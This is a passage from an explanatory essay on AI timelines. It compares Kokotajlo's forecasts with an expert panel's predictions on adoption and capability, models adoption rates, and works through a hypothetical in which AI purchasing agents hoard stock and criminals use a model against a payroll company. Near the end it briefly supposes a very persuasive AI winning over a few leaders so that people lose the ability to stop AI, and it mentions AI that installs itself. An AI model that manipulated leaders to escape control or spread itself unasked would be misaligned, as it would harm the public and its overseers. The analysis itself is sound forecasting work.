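Kokotajlo's figure for today's gain relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's own staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The upper end of a METR study's results was much lower, at 1.2 times normal speed, or a gain of 0.2. Starting from that gain adds about a year to the forecast. The doubling time matters more, because a doubling time of ten months instead of five would push the date back to early 2030.

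This calculation doesn't depend on how many firms use AI, because the coding takes place inside AI companies. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, and says it would be much better for the world if they did the reverse.

### What expert panels expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the project, and Narayanan coauthored the paper. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with a median of 10% among the general public.

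The experts also forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes their results. The 2025 forecast looks slightly low. The share was already 4.1% in 2024, and TechInformed reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed found 5.2% in January and February 2026, so the 2025 figure was probably in between.

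The later forecasts look reasonable so far. The share grew by about 28% a year to reach 6.3% in spring 2026. At that rate, it would reach 8% in spring 2027 and 18% in the second half of 2030, almost exactly as the panel expects.

The panel expects self-driving cars to spread faster than businesses' use of AI. Its median forecast has them making 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. That requires a logistic growth rate k of about 0.75 a year, compared with about 0.5 for business use. So the experts don't seem to think that safety rules must keep adoption slow.

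The panel's forecasts of AI capability have been much too cautious. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

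A forecast for a difficult coding benchmark did worse. The experts' median forecast was 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The panel's success with one adoption forecast over a few months is only limited evidence that its 2030 forecasts will be accurate, because forecasting a few months ahead is much easier. But if capabilities keep arriving earlier than forecast while adoption stays on schedule, the gap between the two will grow. Harms that require few users would then come sooner than the panel's forecasts imply, while harms that require many would come at about the expected time.

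The same experts expect AGI much later than *AI 2027* predicts. They give it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median year if it does is 2050. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires that the system be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour and that most of the panel agree it counts as AGI. A dangerous system that was kept secret wouldn't qualify.

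Economic forecasts also show gradual change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company employees and three other groups about 2030. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in capability but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predicts that total American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster there attributes the slow start to AI's limitations and slow adoption, but warns that competition from the firms that use AI most could force others to adjust faster.

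### Two harms with the same capability date

Suppose that in January 2029 a developer releases an AI agent that can run a company's purchasing without supervision. At the first rumour of a shortage, every copy orders far more than its company needs. A few companies hoarding parts would do little damage, but shortages would become severe once half of all firms used the agent. The same model would let a single criminal group break into a large payroll company.

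If 5% of firms adopt the purchasing agent at release and k is 0.5, half would have it 5.9 years later. A lag of 4 to 16 months seems reasonable for the criminals, based on how soon real attacks followed simulated ones in 2026 and how long an open-weight model of similar ability might take to appear.

| Harm | k is 0.3 | k is 0.5 | k is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortages, when half of firms use the agent | autumn 2038 | late 2034 | spring 2033 |
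| Attack on the payroll company | May 2029 to May 2030 | May 2029 to May 2030 | May 2029 to May 2030 |

If k were 0.25, the shortages would come in late 2040, almost six years later than at 0.5, but the attack would come on the same date. If the developer finished the model a year later, both harms would come a year later. A government that wants to delay the attack therefore has to delay the model's release or the criminals' access to it.

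The lag before the shortages could be much shorter if firms already had similar agents. If an update gave a quarter of firms the new ability at once, half would have it after 2.2 years instead of 5.9. AI that installed itself could also raise k. At a k of 1.5, adoption would go from 5% to 50% in about two years.

The damage would begin before half of firms used the agent. If the damage grows with the square of the share using it, shortages when a quarter of firms use the agent would be a quarter as bad as when half do. At a k of 0.5, adoption would reach a quarter of firms in the autumn of 2032.

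Disagreement about when AI will reach a given capability can shift a forecast more than any of these lags. Kokotajlo's median for AGI and the expert panel's are more than 20 years apart, although their definitions differ. Neither the shortages nor the attack requires AI that matches top experts at everything, so the attack may become possible before even the earliest forecast date for AGI.

The lag before Alexander's point of no return depends on how people would lose the ability to stop AI. It would resemble the lag for the shortages if AI first has to run much of the economy, but would be closer to the lag for the criminals if a very persuasive AI has to win over only a few leaders. This uncertainty is one reason his estimates range from under 3 years to more than 50.
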